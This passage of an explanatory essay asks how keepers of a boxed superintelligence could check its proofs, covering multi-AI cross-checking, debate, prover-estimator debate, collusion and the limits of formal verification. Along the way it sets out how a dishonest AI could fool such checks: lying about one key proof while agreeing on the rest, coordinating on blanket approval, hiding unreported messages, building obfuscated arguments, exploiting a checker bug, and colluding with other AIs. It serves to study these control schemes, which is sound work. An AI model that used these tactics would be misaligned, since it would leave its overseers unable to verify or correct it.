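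Hal's keepers could still use the same arrangement. They could destroy Hal once it had handed over its textbook, then invent their own tests for every chapter that made a measurable claim about small models. Hal would have to guess the tests in advance, and many false claims would fail. But Hal could safely assume that no test would involve a successor more capable than the testers.

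## Having several untrusted AIs check one another

Hal's keepers have no expert as capable as Hal, but they might be able to build one. A second superintelligence could read Hal's proof, design or textbook and earn a reward for each flaw it found. The keepers wouldn't need to trust this critic, as long as they could confirm the flaws it pointed out. In the false proof that 2 = 1, for example, a reader might search the four steps for an hour, but anyone can check the claim that the last step divides by zero.

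If the critic reported no flaw in Hal's work, that would be much weaker evidence, because the critic might have missed a flaw or decided not to report it.

### The Multi-Box Protocol

Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, takes people out of the checking altogether. The protocol assumes that somebody has already built secure boxes and several superintelligences that are very different from one another. Each AI sits in its own box and can't communicate with people. It can communicate with the other AIs only by adding entries to a shared record, as follows:

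1. An AI may ask to change its own software or hardware, and over time these changes are supposed to make it aligned. The other AIs vote on whether each change would make it more able or more willing to escape.
2. When an AI thinks it is aligned, it submits a proof of this in ordinary language. Outside monitors attach a description of its current hardware and software, which the AI can't edit.
3. Each of the others declares the proof valid or points out a flaw. They can see the proof but not one another's verdicts.
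4. Any AI can report a hidden message in another's entries. If the others confirm the report, the system destroys the sender and gives the reporter a very large reward.
5. A program compares past verdicts and looks for the largest set of AIs in which every pair usually agrees. Negozio calls this the "consistent group", and its majority decides which verdicts count as correct.
6. AIs gain reputation for correct verdicts and lose it for incorrect ones.
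7. An AI leaves its box when it has a high reputation and several other AIs with high reputations have accepted its proof. After the first release, an AI that is already free also audits each new candidate.

The rewards in this system are units of reputation, which an AI needs for its own release.

Negozio compares the idea to an old story about students who say they missed an exam because of a flat tyre. The professor puts them in separate rooms and asks each which tyre it was. Students telling the truth will agree. If four liars haven't prepared an answer and guess at random, they will all name the same tyre only one time in 64.

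A theorem supports the analogy. Suppose each honest AI gets a random 10% of its verdicts wrong. Two honest AIs agree when they are both right or both wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. The theorem assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees only 50% of the time. With ten AIs and 500 entries to judge, the program then has less than a 0.5% chance of failing to identify exactly which AIs are honest.

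But the theorem assumes the most important point, that dishonest AIs can't agree with anyone more often than chance. A sensible liar would agree with the honest AIs most of the time. Hal, for example, could judge 499 entries honestly and lie only about the one proof that mattered to it. It would then agree with the honest AIs about as often as they agree with one another, so the program would include it in the consistent group and it would have an excellent reputation.

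### Whether isolated AIs can agree on a lie

Liars have trouble with the tyre question because none of the four tyres is an obvious choice. The boxed AIs, however, only have to say "valid" or "invalid", and "accept every proof" is an easy policy to think of. Suppose six of the ten AIs follow it and the other four are honest. The six always agree about proofs, so they could easily become the largest consistent group. Their majority would then declare every proof valid, and the honest AIs would lose reputation whenever they pointed out a flaw.

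Negozio discusses a similar objection, that the AIs might all give "aligned" a false meaning that suits them. Negozio replies that there are infinitely many false meanings but only one true one, so AIs that can't communicate could converge only on the truth. (An answer that stands out enough for people or AIs to converge on it without communicating is called a Schelling point.) Negozio also relies on a conjecture that intelligent agents' opinions converge on the truth as the agents become more intelligent.

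Even if the conjecture is right, it is about what the AIs believe. They could all know exactly what people mean by "aligned" and still vote for whatever gets them out of their boxes. They wouldn't need to agree on a false definition to do this, and voting for release is at least as obvious a choice as voting truthfully.

The protocol also gives the AIs a common interest. It assumes that they want to be released and that this will make them behave honestly. But an AI that wants to be released to pursue its own goals has little reason to change those goals first. It would do better to keep them and submit a false proof, and other AIs in the same position would also benefit if the system accepted false proofs.

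The AIs might be able to coordinate without communicating. Negozio advises against destroying the remaining AIs after the first release, because they would foresee it and might decide from the start that they had nothing to lose by cheating. This advice draws on functional decision theory. Yudkowsky used a closely related theory to argue that Christiano's separate genies could settle on the same plan. If the AIs reason this way about the people running the protocol, they may also reason this way about one another.

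Negozio's answer to hidden messages is that an AI can't receive a message without detecting it. However, an AI could detect a message meant for it and not report it. It would lose the reward for reporting, but it might expect to gain more from the plot. If the plotters controlled the consistent group, they could also reject an honest AI's report and damage its reputation.

The protocol includes some sensible precautions. No AI starts with a large writable memory, which it might use to simulate the others and predict their verdicts. People could also run several separate groups and wait until each had a candidate for release. The candidates would then audit one another, and a single aligned one could stop the rest. This is a good safeguard if at least one candidate is aligned, but if none is, they can all approve one another.

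Negozio acknowledges that the protocol doesn't specify how to build the boxes or make the AIs different enough. It would also need a lot of computing power, and adding boxes makes it more likely that some AI escapes. If each of ten boxes had an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one failed would be about 40%.

### Errors that models share

Even honest AIs could agree on something false if they all made the same mistake. The theorem rules this out by assuming that honest AIs make their mistakes independently, but today's language models don't.

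*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions with up to ten answers each. Every model got the same 160 questions wrong. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would typically have chosen the most popular wrong answer to a question. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of them did.

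Those models are now old, but better ones may make more similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. Using models from different companies didn't always help, as a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable, even after adjusting for the agreement that comes from being right more often. Nobody knows whether this trend would continue to superintelligence.

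When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer.

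So the vote often rejected a right answer that some model had given. If that model could have proved its answer to a person, the vote would have been unnecessary. This is a good reason to use several AIs to raise objections that people can check, rather than to count the AIs' verdicts, which is what the Multi-Box Protocol does.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to get such objections. Two AIs take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

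Suppose Hal claims that 1,024 numbers add up to a certain total, and a rival says that the total is wrong. Hal has to state a total for each half of the list, and the judge checks that these two totals add up to the first. If Hal's overall total is wrong, at least one of the half totals must be wrong too. The rival picks a half with a wrong total, and Hal has to divide it again. After ten rounds only one number is left, and the judge can catch Hal by looking it up, without adding up the list.

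The same method works for questions that would be hopeless to check directly. In chess, for example, checking whether White can force a win within 100 moves could require examining more positions than anyone ever could. But if two perfect players play each other, a judge who knows the rules can find the answer by watching one game.

Irving and colleagues prove that a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE, the large class that interactive proofs also cover, by judging a debate between two AIs that both play perfectly. A judge who looks at the evidence directly can settle only questions in NP. They also ran a small experiment in which two AIs argued about a picture of a handwritten digit by revealing pixels to a weak image classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

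The theorem assumes perfect players, who always know which half of the list to attack, but a real rival may know that Hal is wrong without knowing where the error is.

### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people played the AIs. A dishonest debater could often make an argument containing a fatal mistake that the honest debater had no practical way to find. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

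For example, suppose Hal claims that 8,051 is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 44 and none from 45 to 89. The rival knows that 83 is a factor, so it challenges the second part and wins.

Now suppose the number has 617 digits and is the product of two large primes. Quick tests can show that such a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both AIs know that Hal's claim is false. Hal splits the claim in two, saying that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. At least one part must be wrong, but if the rival could always tell which one as Hal kept dividing the range, it could find a factor. If nobody can factor the number, the rival has to guess at each split and will almost certainly end up attacking a true statement.

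Barnes and Christiano offer this only as an illustration, since the rival might persuade the judge that a proof based on a quick test is more trustworthy. But they found they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. They then defend that claim in the same way, and so on. If the answer is wrong, about 10 of the first 20 claims will be false, and the debater can build on all 20 without knowing which are false.

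The judge can't reject every long argument that the other side can't refute, because an honest argument may be just as long. Whether or not the argument is honest, one debater says the steps are very likely right, and the other says there must be a mistake somewhere. Spot checks don't help much. If one step of a 10,000-step argument is wrong, someone who checks 100 steps at random has only a 1% chance of finding it.

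This is a problem for the keepers, because a completely honest rival as clever as Hal could still lose. Hal could win without knowing where its own argument went wrong.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the mistake. One AI, the prover, makes a claim and divides it into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each smaller claim is to be true. The prover must then pick one estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that smaller claim. A person judges the last claim. The prover's reward is larger the further off the estimates are, but only if it gets the direction right.

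Suppose the prover supports a false claim with ten smaller ones, exactly one of which is false, and neither AI can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one the prover chooses is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. So the prover earns very little, even though the estimator never found out which smaller claim was false.

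Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if the prover divides each claim into only a few parts, an estimator can always do this well on average, using not much more computing power than the prover. Their bound on the extra computing includes a factor of 64 for two parts and more than a billion for ten.

An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is "stable", meaning that small doubts about the parts can't cause a large doubt about the whole. For example, if two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, then even if a sixth of the studies turned out to be worthless, most of the evidence would still support it. An argument that fails if any one of 1,000 steps is wrong is much less stable. The estimator can defeat it by expressing a little doubt about every step, even if they are all correct. (The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the definition of stability, because a mistake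 in the earlier one had made the main theorem wrong.)

The method rejects false arguments, but also true ones that are unstable. This caution suits Hal's keepers, but it may leave them with no argument they can accept. An argument that a successor is safe could easily be unstable, because a single hidden trigger would make the conclusion false.

The guarantee against dishonest provers also holds only on average over many questions. Hal could answer nearly all of them truthfully and lie about the successor, and the average would barely change. One researcher admired the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem in practice.

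### What the experiments found

Experiments with current models have had mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model answer programming or logic problems and a critic say whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. They compared this judge with one that heard only from the model that had answered.

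The experiment used five combinations of models. In three of them, the critic improved the judge's score by 14 to 16 percentage points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. In the other two combinations, the critic made no clear difference.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two failures, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to repeat its objections without testing them. Elasky and colleagues warn that five combinations are too few to establish a general rule. Hal's rival would know more than a human judge, but people might find its objections too hard to check.

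A single critique gave most of the benefit, and longer arguments added nothing measurable. That suits the keepers, who have good reason to limit how much a hostile AI can say to them.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on people. In experiments with 507 participants, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. In the main experiment, people were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. When people heard from only one AI, which might be defending either claim, their accuracy didn't improve.

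A gain of 16 points is substantial, but there were only two claims to choose from, so guessing would have been right half the time. The debates were also short, with at most 300 words from each side. When groups of people took weighted votes, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, which is still poor for deciding whether to build a superintelligence.

The AI judges did worse relative to their starting accuracy. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% in one set-up, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could have been chance. Panels of AI judges didn't do significantly better after a debate either. When the judges on a panel were all alike, outnumbered judges were more likely to give up their answer if it was right than if it was wrong. On diverse panels, they were more likely to give it up if it was wrong, which is some evidence for Negozio's emphasis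 on diversity.

In all these experiments, the AIs argued as people had told them to. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' study had no reason to help each other, but Hal and its rival might have one.

### Whether the AIs would collude

Collusion means that several AIs coordinate to deceive the people who rely on them to check one another. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that people can readily prevent it, even among superintelligent systems that they don't trust individually. A later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, restates the argument and lists conditions that make collusion difficult:

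- A large number of AIs would have to take part, and one defector would be enough to ruin the plan.
- The AIs have different histories, knowledge and objectives, and some earn their rewards by finding fault with others.
- They can communicate only through a few restricted channels.
- Each makes a single decision, without a history of dealings with the others, and knows little about the wider situation.

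Drexler points out that engineers have ordinary reasons to build systems this way. People who want good answers will ask several different AIs, use others as critics, and give each one only the information its task requires. In this design, the AIs answer questions or do limited jobs, and people choose which plans to carry out.

The usual objection, also raised against Christiano's genies, is that if 20 AIs far more intelligent than people could all do better by cooperating, they could predict one another well enough to do it. People couldn't join such an arrangement, because they can't predict a superintelligence well enough. On this view, it is arrogant to expect the AIs to betray one another just because somebody set up incentives for them to do so.

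Drexler replied that rejecting such a promising approach would require something like a theorem, not just general remarks about clever entities. The critics admit that they have no theorem and that some possible set of 20 superintelligences would betray one another, but they doubt that people could find such a set with current training methods.

A simple calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose a plot succeeds only if all 20 AIs join it and keep quiet, and each thinks any other AI is 95% likely to do so. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all 19 others will join is about 38%. An AI that gets nothing from a failed plot should then expose it if the keepers' reward is worth more than 38% of what the AI would gain from success. But if the AIs think so much alike that either all will join or all will refuse, the chance is 95%, and the reward has to be worth more than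 95% of that gain. The keepers may have little to offer that compares with a share of the world, and the AIs also have to believe that the keepers will deliver the reward.

Giving the AIs different goals doesn't necessarily make them enemies. Some defenders of Drexler's view argue that two AIs that each want to remake the world are rivals, so one might side with people against the other. But like the genies that wanted paperclips and staples, they might both gain from a deal, such as getting rid of human control and then tossing a coin for the world. Only an AI that wanted the exact opposite of what Hal wanted would have nothing to gain from a deal, and nobody knows how to give an AI such precise goals.

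Restricting communication between AIs has proved difficult even with current systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), co-written by staff at METR, which evaluates AI models, found that agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages.

Critics also worry that AIs looking for deception in one another have to think about other minds and how to deceive them, which people would prefer a dangerous AI not to be good at. These critics would rather have one AI that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts to think about anything else.

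Drexler's case is strongest for large numbers of specialised systems that remember nothing between tasks and may have no long-term goals that collusion would serve. It is much weaker for a debate between Hal and one rival, because only two AIs have to cooperate and each knows that the other is a superintelligence in a box. One researcher who finds Drexler's argument convincing still expects collusion to become almost certain in a two-player game like debate as the players become more intelligent.

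## How much of the alignment problem can be checked

Suppose Hal can't escape, the checker never accepts a false proof, and only the checker's verdict leaves the box. The keepers could then believe every "yes", but they would still have to decide what to ask.

### A machine that only confirms theorems

In an imaginary conversation about this problem, Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways it could do harm. Alice puts the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, and Bob points out that the currents in its circuits would also give off radio waves. She runs it inside three layers of simulation and limits its answers to a few bits. He replies that a hostile AI could use even those few bits to steer people towards a future that suits it.

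Alice finally proposes what became known as the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, named after the standard axioms of set theory. People choose the theorems in advance, and the AI looks for proofs from those axioms. A verifier checks each proof and outputs 0 or 1, and then thermite destroys the verifier. Bob agrees that this "might actually work" but says it is now useless.

Alice suggests asking the machine about the Riemann hypothesis, and Bob asks how the answer would save the world. She says the machine could take mathematics further than people would get in two hundred years. Bob answers from the experience of MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky founded. He says most of its researchers' work was thinking up theorems. They hardly ever knew exactly which theorem they wanted to prove, and when they did, proving it delayed them by a week at most. If they had always had Alice's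 machine, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but theirs would be ahead by perhaps a week or a month.

So Alice wants the AI to suggest theorems too. It might outline a "tiling" agent, which builds successors that share its goals and build further successors in the same way, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Bob thinks this brings back the danger, because the AI can now choose which ideas people build on.

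Hal could do this without proving anything false. For example, it might offer a design with a proof that the agent will never change its goals. The keepers would probably be pleased, since they don't want a friendly successor to turn hostile. But the same theorem means nobody could ever correct a mistake in the agent's goals.

Recent progress somewhat supports Bob's objection. By late 2026 AI models had written machine-checkable proofs of many theorems, so people already have something like Alice's machine, although it is neither boxed nor superintelligent. But nobody has yet stated a theorem whose proof would show that a superintelligent successor is safe to run.

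Bob may still underestimate the machine. A researcher with a vague idea could write 50 versions of it as theorems and find out the same day which ones the machine can prove. That would make it easier to find the right theorem, and the researcher would still choose all the candidates.

### If one theorem were enough

In a debate with Richard Ngo, another writer on AI risk, Yudkowsky said he would switch to a plan that came down to "output a machine-readable proof of this theorem and the world is saved", if people really had one. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes the remark, along with his imagined example of aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers.

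This is consistent with Bob's objection, because nobody knows of such a theorem. It also doesn't support using Hal, because Yudkowsky wanted to build a much shallower AI, which would learn a huge number of proof patterns by practising against itself and then search through them very deeply. He thought such an AI might prove theorems beyond human reach without having goals in the wider world. He wasn't certain, because people prove theorems with the same abilities they use to make tools and deal with one another, and an AI might acquire them too.

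If the right theorem existed, the keepers might not need a superintelligence. Using Hal is worth the risk only for requests that people can specify and no safer AI can satisfy. Such requests become rarer as ordinary AI systems get better at proofs.

### Recognising a friendly mind before anyone can build one

In 2010 Yudkowsky gave a more general argument against the proposal, in a comment under *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*. He said that it would need three things to be true at the same time:

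1. People can prove that a mind is friendly even if a hostile superintelligence built it.
2. People can build a hostile superintelligence.
3. People can't build a friendly AI directly.

He thought this combination very improbable. The main difficulty is that anyone who could recognise friendliness in a mind built by an enemy would probably know enough to build a friendly mind themselves. One commenter compared this to space suits for horses, which nobody made because by the time people could reach the Moon, they also had electric vehicles to drive there.

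Another commenter didn't accept the comparison. Yudkowsky had argued for years that friendliness is much harder than intelligence, so people could well learn to build a superintelligence long before a friendly one. This argument is a good reason to expect the second and third conditions to hold together, but it doesn't make the first more likely.

Yudkowsky also had a different use for proofs in mind. He wanted well-meaning programmers to build a fairly simple AI that would then improve itself through perhaps a billion changes. If each change had a one in a billion chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the goals would survive all the changes only about 37% of the time. Proofs could make each change much safer, but they would only preserve the programmers' original good intentions. A finished mind from Hal has no such starting point, so people would need considerably stronger methods to verify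 it.

Christiano replied that Yudkowsky underestimated how much it helps to have a superintelligence write the proof. People would need a formal language that can express friendliness and in which Hal can find a proof, but they wouldn't need to know how to find the proof themselves. Christiano admitted that creating this language might be as hard as the original problem.

He also thought people were very unlikely to be able to build a friendly AI before a hostile one. He noted that he and Yudkowsky could both be right, in which case "we are in trouble."

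Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose somebody will eventually be able to build a hostile superintelligence, with a 5% chance that people can build a friendly AI first and a 5% chance that Yudkowsky's three conditions all hold at some point. That leaves a 90% chance that the hostile AI comes first and people can't verify anything it designs until they no longer need its help.

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that recognising friendliness takes almost as much understanding as creating it. Factoring shows that this isn't true of all problems, but everyone already knows how to define a factor. Christiano also has to assume that people can define friendliness without learning how to build it, that the definition will survive Hal's search for loopholes, and that some friendly design has a proof Hal can find. Mathematicians often misstate much simpler ideas even when nobody is trying to exploit their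 mistakes, so Yudkowsky seems to have the stronger argument when the request is for a whole friendly mind.

His argument is weaker against smaller requests. One of Christiano's readers suggested giving Hal only the parts of the problem for which people can securely check a proof. Another reader expected such parts to be rare.

### From lemmas to a successor

The table lists six things the keepers might ask for, starting with the easiest to specify.

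| Request | What people must supply | What remains unchecked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A mathematical lemma | The exact statement | Whether the result is useful |
| Verified software or secure hardware | Rules for its behaviour and a model of the machine | Effects on other systems, and whether the real machine matches the model |
| A molecular design | A model of the chemistry and a definition of success | Effects that the model omits, especially in living things |
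| An interpretable learning algorithm | A measure of performance and a definition of "interpretable" | How the resulting AI behaves in new situations |
| A limited successor | A task, a limit on side effects, and a model of the surroundings | Effects outside the model, and how people use the results |
| A fully aligned successor | A definition of human interests and a way to settle conflicts between them | Whether the definition is right, and everything the world model omits |

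A lemma is a small theorem that helps prove a larger one. The keepers can state it exactly, and they need to learn only that it is true.

Software is harder, but people can write down many of the properties they want. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, give the example of a computer that nobody can get into without valid credentials. They would have AI write the code and the proof but keep people in charge of the specification, with AI helping them make sure it is complete.

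Proving that a program won't harm other systems is much harder than proving that the program itself is secure. A programmer who likes the idea of proof-carrying code gave the example of an old database server on the internet with a bug that nobody knows about, triggered by a certain series of ordinary requests. Proving that a new program will never send that series would require a specification that describes the server, including the bug. The same is true of every other system the program might contact. A program that contacts no other systems avoids the problem, but it has few uses.

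*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* stresses that a machine's owner also has to know that the hardware matches the proof's description, without manufacturing defects or secret additions. Hal's keepers might have the right design but run it on a flawed or altered chip. An inspector who could examine 1,000 transistors every second would need about 116 days to check a chip with ten billion.

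Engineers can sometimes verify a machine's physical behaviour as well, if they have a good model of it. Ammann wants AI to find "certificates", mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check. For example, suppose a controller halves the error in a room's temperature every minute, so that an error of 8 degrees becomes 4, then 2, then 1. The square of the error falls from 64 to 16, 4 and 1. If an engineer can show that the square always falls to a quarter of its previous value each minute, whatever the starting temperature, then the room must settle at the right temperature, and the engineer doesn't have to trace every way the temperature could change.

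The quantity that falls is called a Lyapunov function. People can find one for a heater themselves, but finding one for a whole power grid can be extremely difficult. This is a good request for Hal, because people can check the answer without needing to know how Hal found it. The result still applies to the real grid only as far as their model of it is accurate.

Molecular designs depend even more on the model. According to the IP-oracle proposal, nanotechnology could be powerful enough to prevent an AI catastrophe, if anyone could specify it. Some defenders of formal methods point out that physicists already have equations that appear to cover everything in ordinary life. Critics reply that people can have the equations without being able to use them. Someone who knew only the fundamental laws and had never seen water freeze couldn't work out what ice does under high pressure. Scientists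 fill such gaps with measurements, which proofs can't replace.

The model would also need data about whatever the molecule might affect. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* cites a project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce about 1.4 million petabytes, and the map would cover only one person. It would therefore be far better to request a molecule that works inside a sealed factory than a drug.

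### Readable learning algorithms

The IP-oracle proposal also includes a request for an AI that people could understand. The keepers would define a class of readable programs and ask for the one that best fits some training data. If several tied, they would take the first in a fixed order, so Hal couldn't choose which program they got.

The program could still be dangerous for ordinary reasons, because doing well on the training data doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. The keepers would have to find such problems by reading the program, and somebody would first have to define "readable" formally. A limit on length wouldn't be enough, since even a short program can be hard to understand. The Collatz rule takes only a few lines of code, yet mathematicians worked for decades without settling whether it always leads to 1.

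Tegmark and Omohundro would let a neural network learn first and then translate what it learned into ordinary code. They argue that neural networks are powerful because of how they learn, not how they run, so the code needn't be slower. In a toy example from Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI*, an automated tool analyzed a network that had learned to add and wrote Python code that did the same thing. The researchers then proved that the code works for all numbers, not just those in the training data.

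Many useful skills, unlike addition, have no clear definition of what they should do, and some may be lost when an AI is translated into code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that a physicist could typically write a program to steer a rocket, but not one that recognises their mother the way they do. The translated AI would have only the skills that people or other AIs had managed to put into code. *Formal Verification is Overrated* doubts that such software could compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If it couldn't, people would want to keep using the unverified networks for those tasks.

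### Limited and fully aligned successors

A limited successor might run a power grid for one year and then shut down. The time limit is easy to state, but the limit on side effects raises the database problem again, now for everything the successor could affect.

Methods for verifying what present AI agents will do are still limited. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveyed 38 studies on verifying agents' plans. The only approach anyone had demonstrated in real use was monitoring the agent as it works, which gives guarantees only one or a few steps ahead. In one study, blocking most individually unsafe actions didn't reliably lead to safely completed tasks. For example, a monitor on a power grid might correctly block a dangerous switching operation but leave the grid stuck halfway through a change.

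People can also remove the limits themselves. *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes a hypothetical AI that only gives advice. If someone's program repeatedly asks it for a robot's next command and passes each answer to the robot, the AI is effectively running the robot. A proof about each piece of advice wouldn't cover what all the pieces do together.

The fully aligned successor is the hardest to specify. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that no consistent formal description can capture human values completely, because people hold many values that conflict. For example, a complete description would have to specify how much privacy people should give up to prevent one murder, and no answer would represent everyone. The paper mainly objects to permanently fixed descriptions, because they become less reliable as an AI grows more capable and meets new situations.

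The keepers could instead ask for a successor that people can always correct, which doesn't require a complete list of human values. But they would need a formal definition of correction. The definition would have to exclude a successor that persuades people to ask for what it would have done anyway, then obeys every correction.

Ammann's programme takes a more practical approach by studying how people with different interests could agree on acceptable risks and how to combine their preferences. This could work well for a power grid, because its users might settle on a risk of one major blackout in 50 years, and an engineer can put that number in a specification. There is no similar number for everything a superintelligence might do.

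Even a perfect definition wouldn't let people certify every safe design. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any sound verification system has a limit that more computing power can't remove, because a single case can contain more information than the system can describe. This limit is less of a problem for the keepers because they need to verify only one design, and they can require Hal to build it so that people can verify it.

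The hardest part of alignment to check is therefore whether the specification says what people want, and Hal's proofs can't settle that.

### Using checked results as steps

The keepers could stay near the top of the list and use the results to make later steps safer. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with easy specifications that are valuable in themselves, such as secure computers, private communications and reliable infrastructure. As an example of how poor existing security can be, they report that the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was eight zeros for 15 years.

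They would protect nuclear weapons and dangerous biology laboratories first, then the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them. The chips would run only programs that came with a proof of safety. A terrorist who wanted to use AI to make a virus would have to supply similar proofs to use the AI that designs molecules, the machine that makes DNA and the drone that spreads the virus.

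*AI Security Priorities* (2026) more modestly suggests proving that an AI agent can operate only in approved systems, that sensitive processes stay isolated, and that limits on sending data out hold. Verification can't remove every risk, but it could secure a large share of the vulnerable parts, and AI that writes code may make it practical. The keepers could use these proofs to build a better box before they put anything like Hal in it.

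One objection is that protecting existing infrastructure doesn't stop a hostile AI that might build its own factories and computers underground or in space. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan works only if all sufficiently powerful hardware requires proofs, which would take agreement among governments and manufacturers. Defenders of the plan accept this and expect the period before such an agreement to be the most dangerous.

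*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* adds that AI may not help enough with the difficult modelling until it is superintelligent, which would be too late. Hal's keepers already have a superintelligence, but they still have to test any model of the world it gives them. Such a model is a set of factual claims, unlike a proof, which they can check without trusting Hal.

The keepers could also ask Hal for a faster proof checker, which could handle much longer proofs about a successor. They could then use their old checker to verify that the new one is sound. But if Hal knows of a bug in the old checker, it can use the bug to get a flawed new checker accepted. The new checker makes the keepers safer only if it is also short enough for people to examine it themselves.

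The plan in *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* would use an AI's proofs to gain time. Its author calls a very similar earlier plan "stupid" and hopes other people will improve it. The AI would solve formally defined problems in fields such as finance and materials science, earning its owners $100 billion or more. They would spend the money on an international organisation that finds dangerous AI research, persuades people to stop it and supports bans. The author puts the yearly budgets of the American intelligence agencies NSA and CIA at $10 billion and $15 billion, so $100 billion could fund both for about four years.

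A commenter pointed out that this is two plans, one to get rich and one to save the world with the money. Plenty of capable people are already trying to make money with AI, and it might be easier to persuade a billionaire or a government to pay. Another warned that an AI worth so much would attract thieves. The organisation would also use the AI to break widely used encryption and find unknown flaws in software, and those methods could do enormous damage if they leaked.

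The AI's proofs would help only with the steps that people can define formally. No proof could stop the organisation from abusing its power or make governments enforce a ban. The author also expects that individuals will eventually be able to do dangerous AI research at home unless countries agree to limit computing power.
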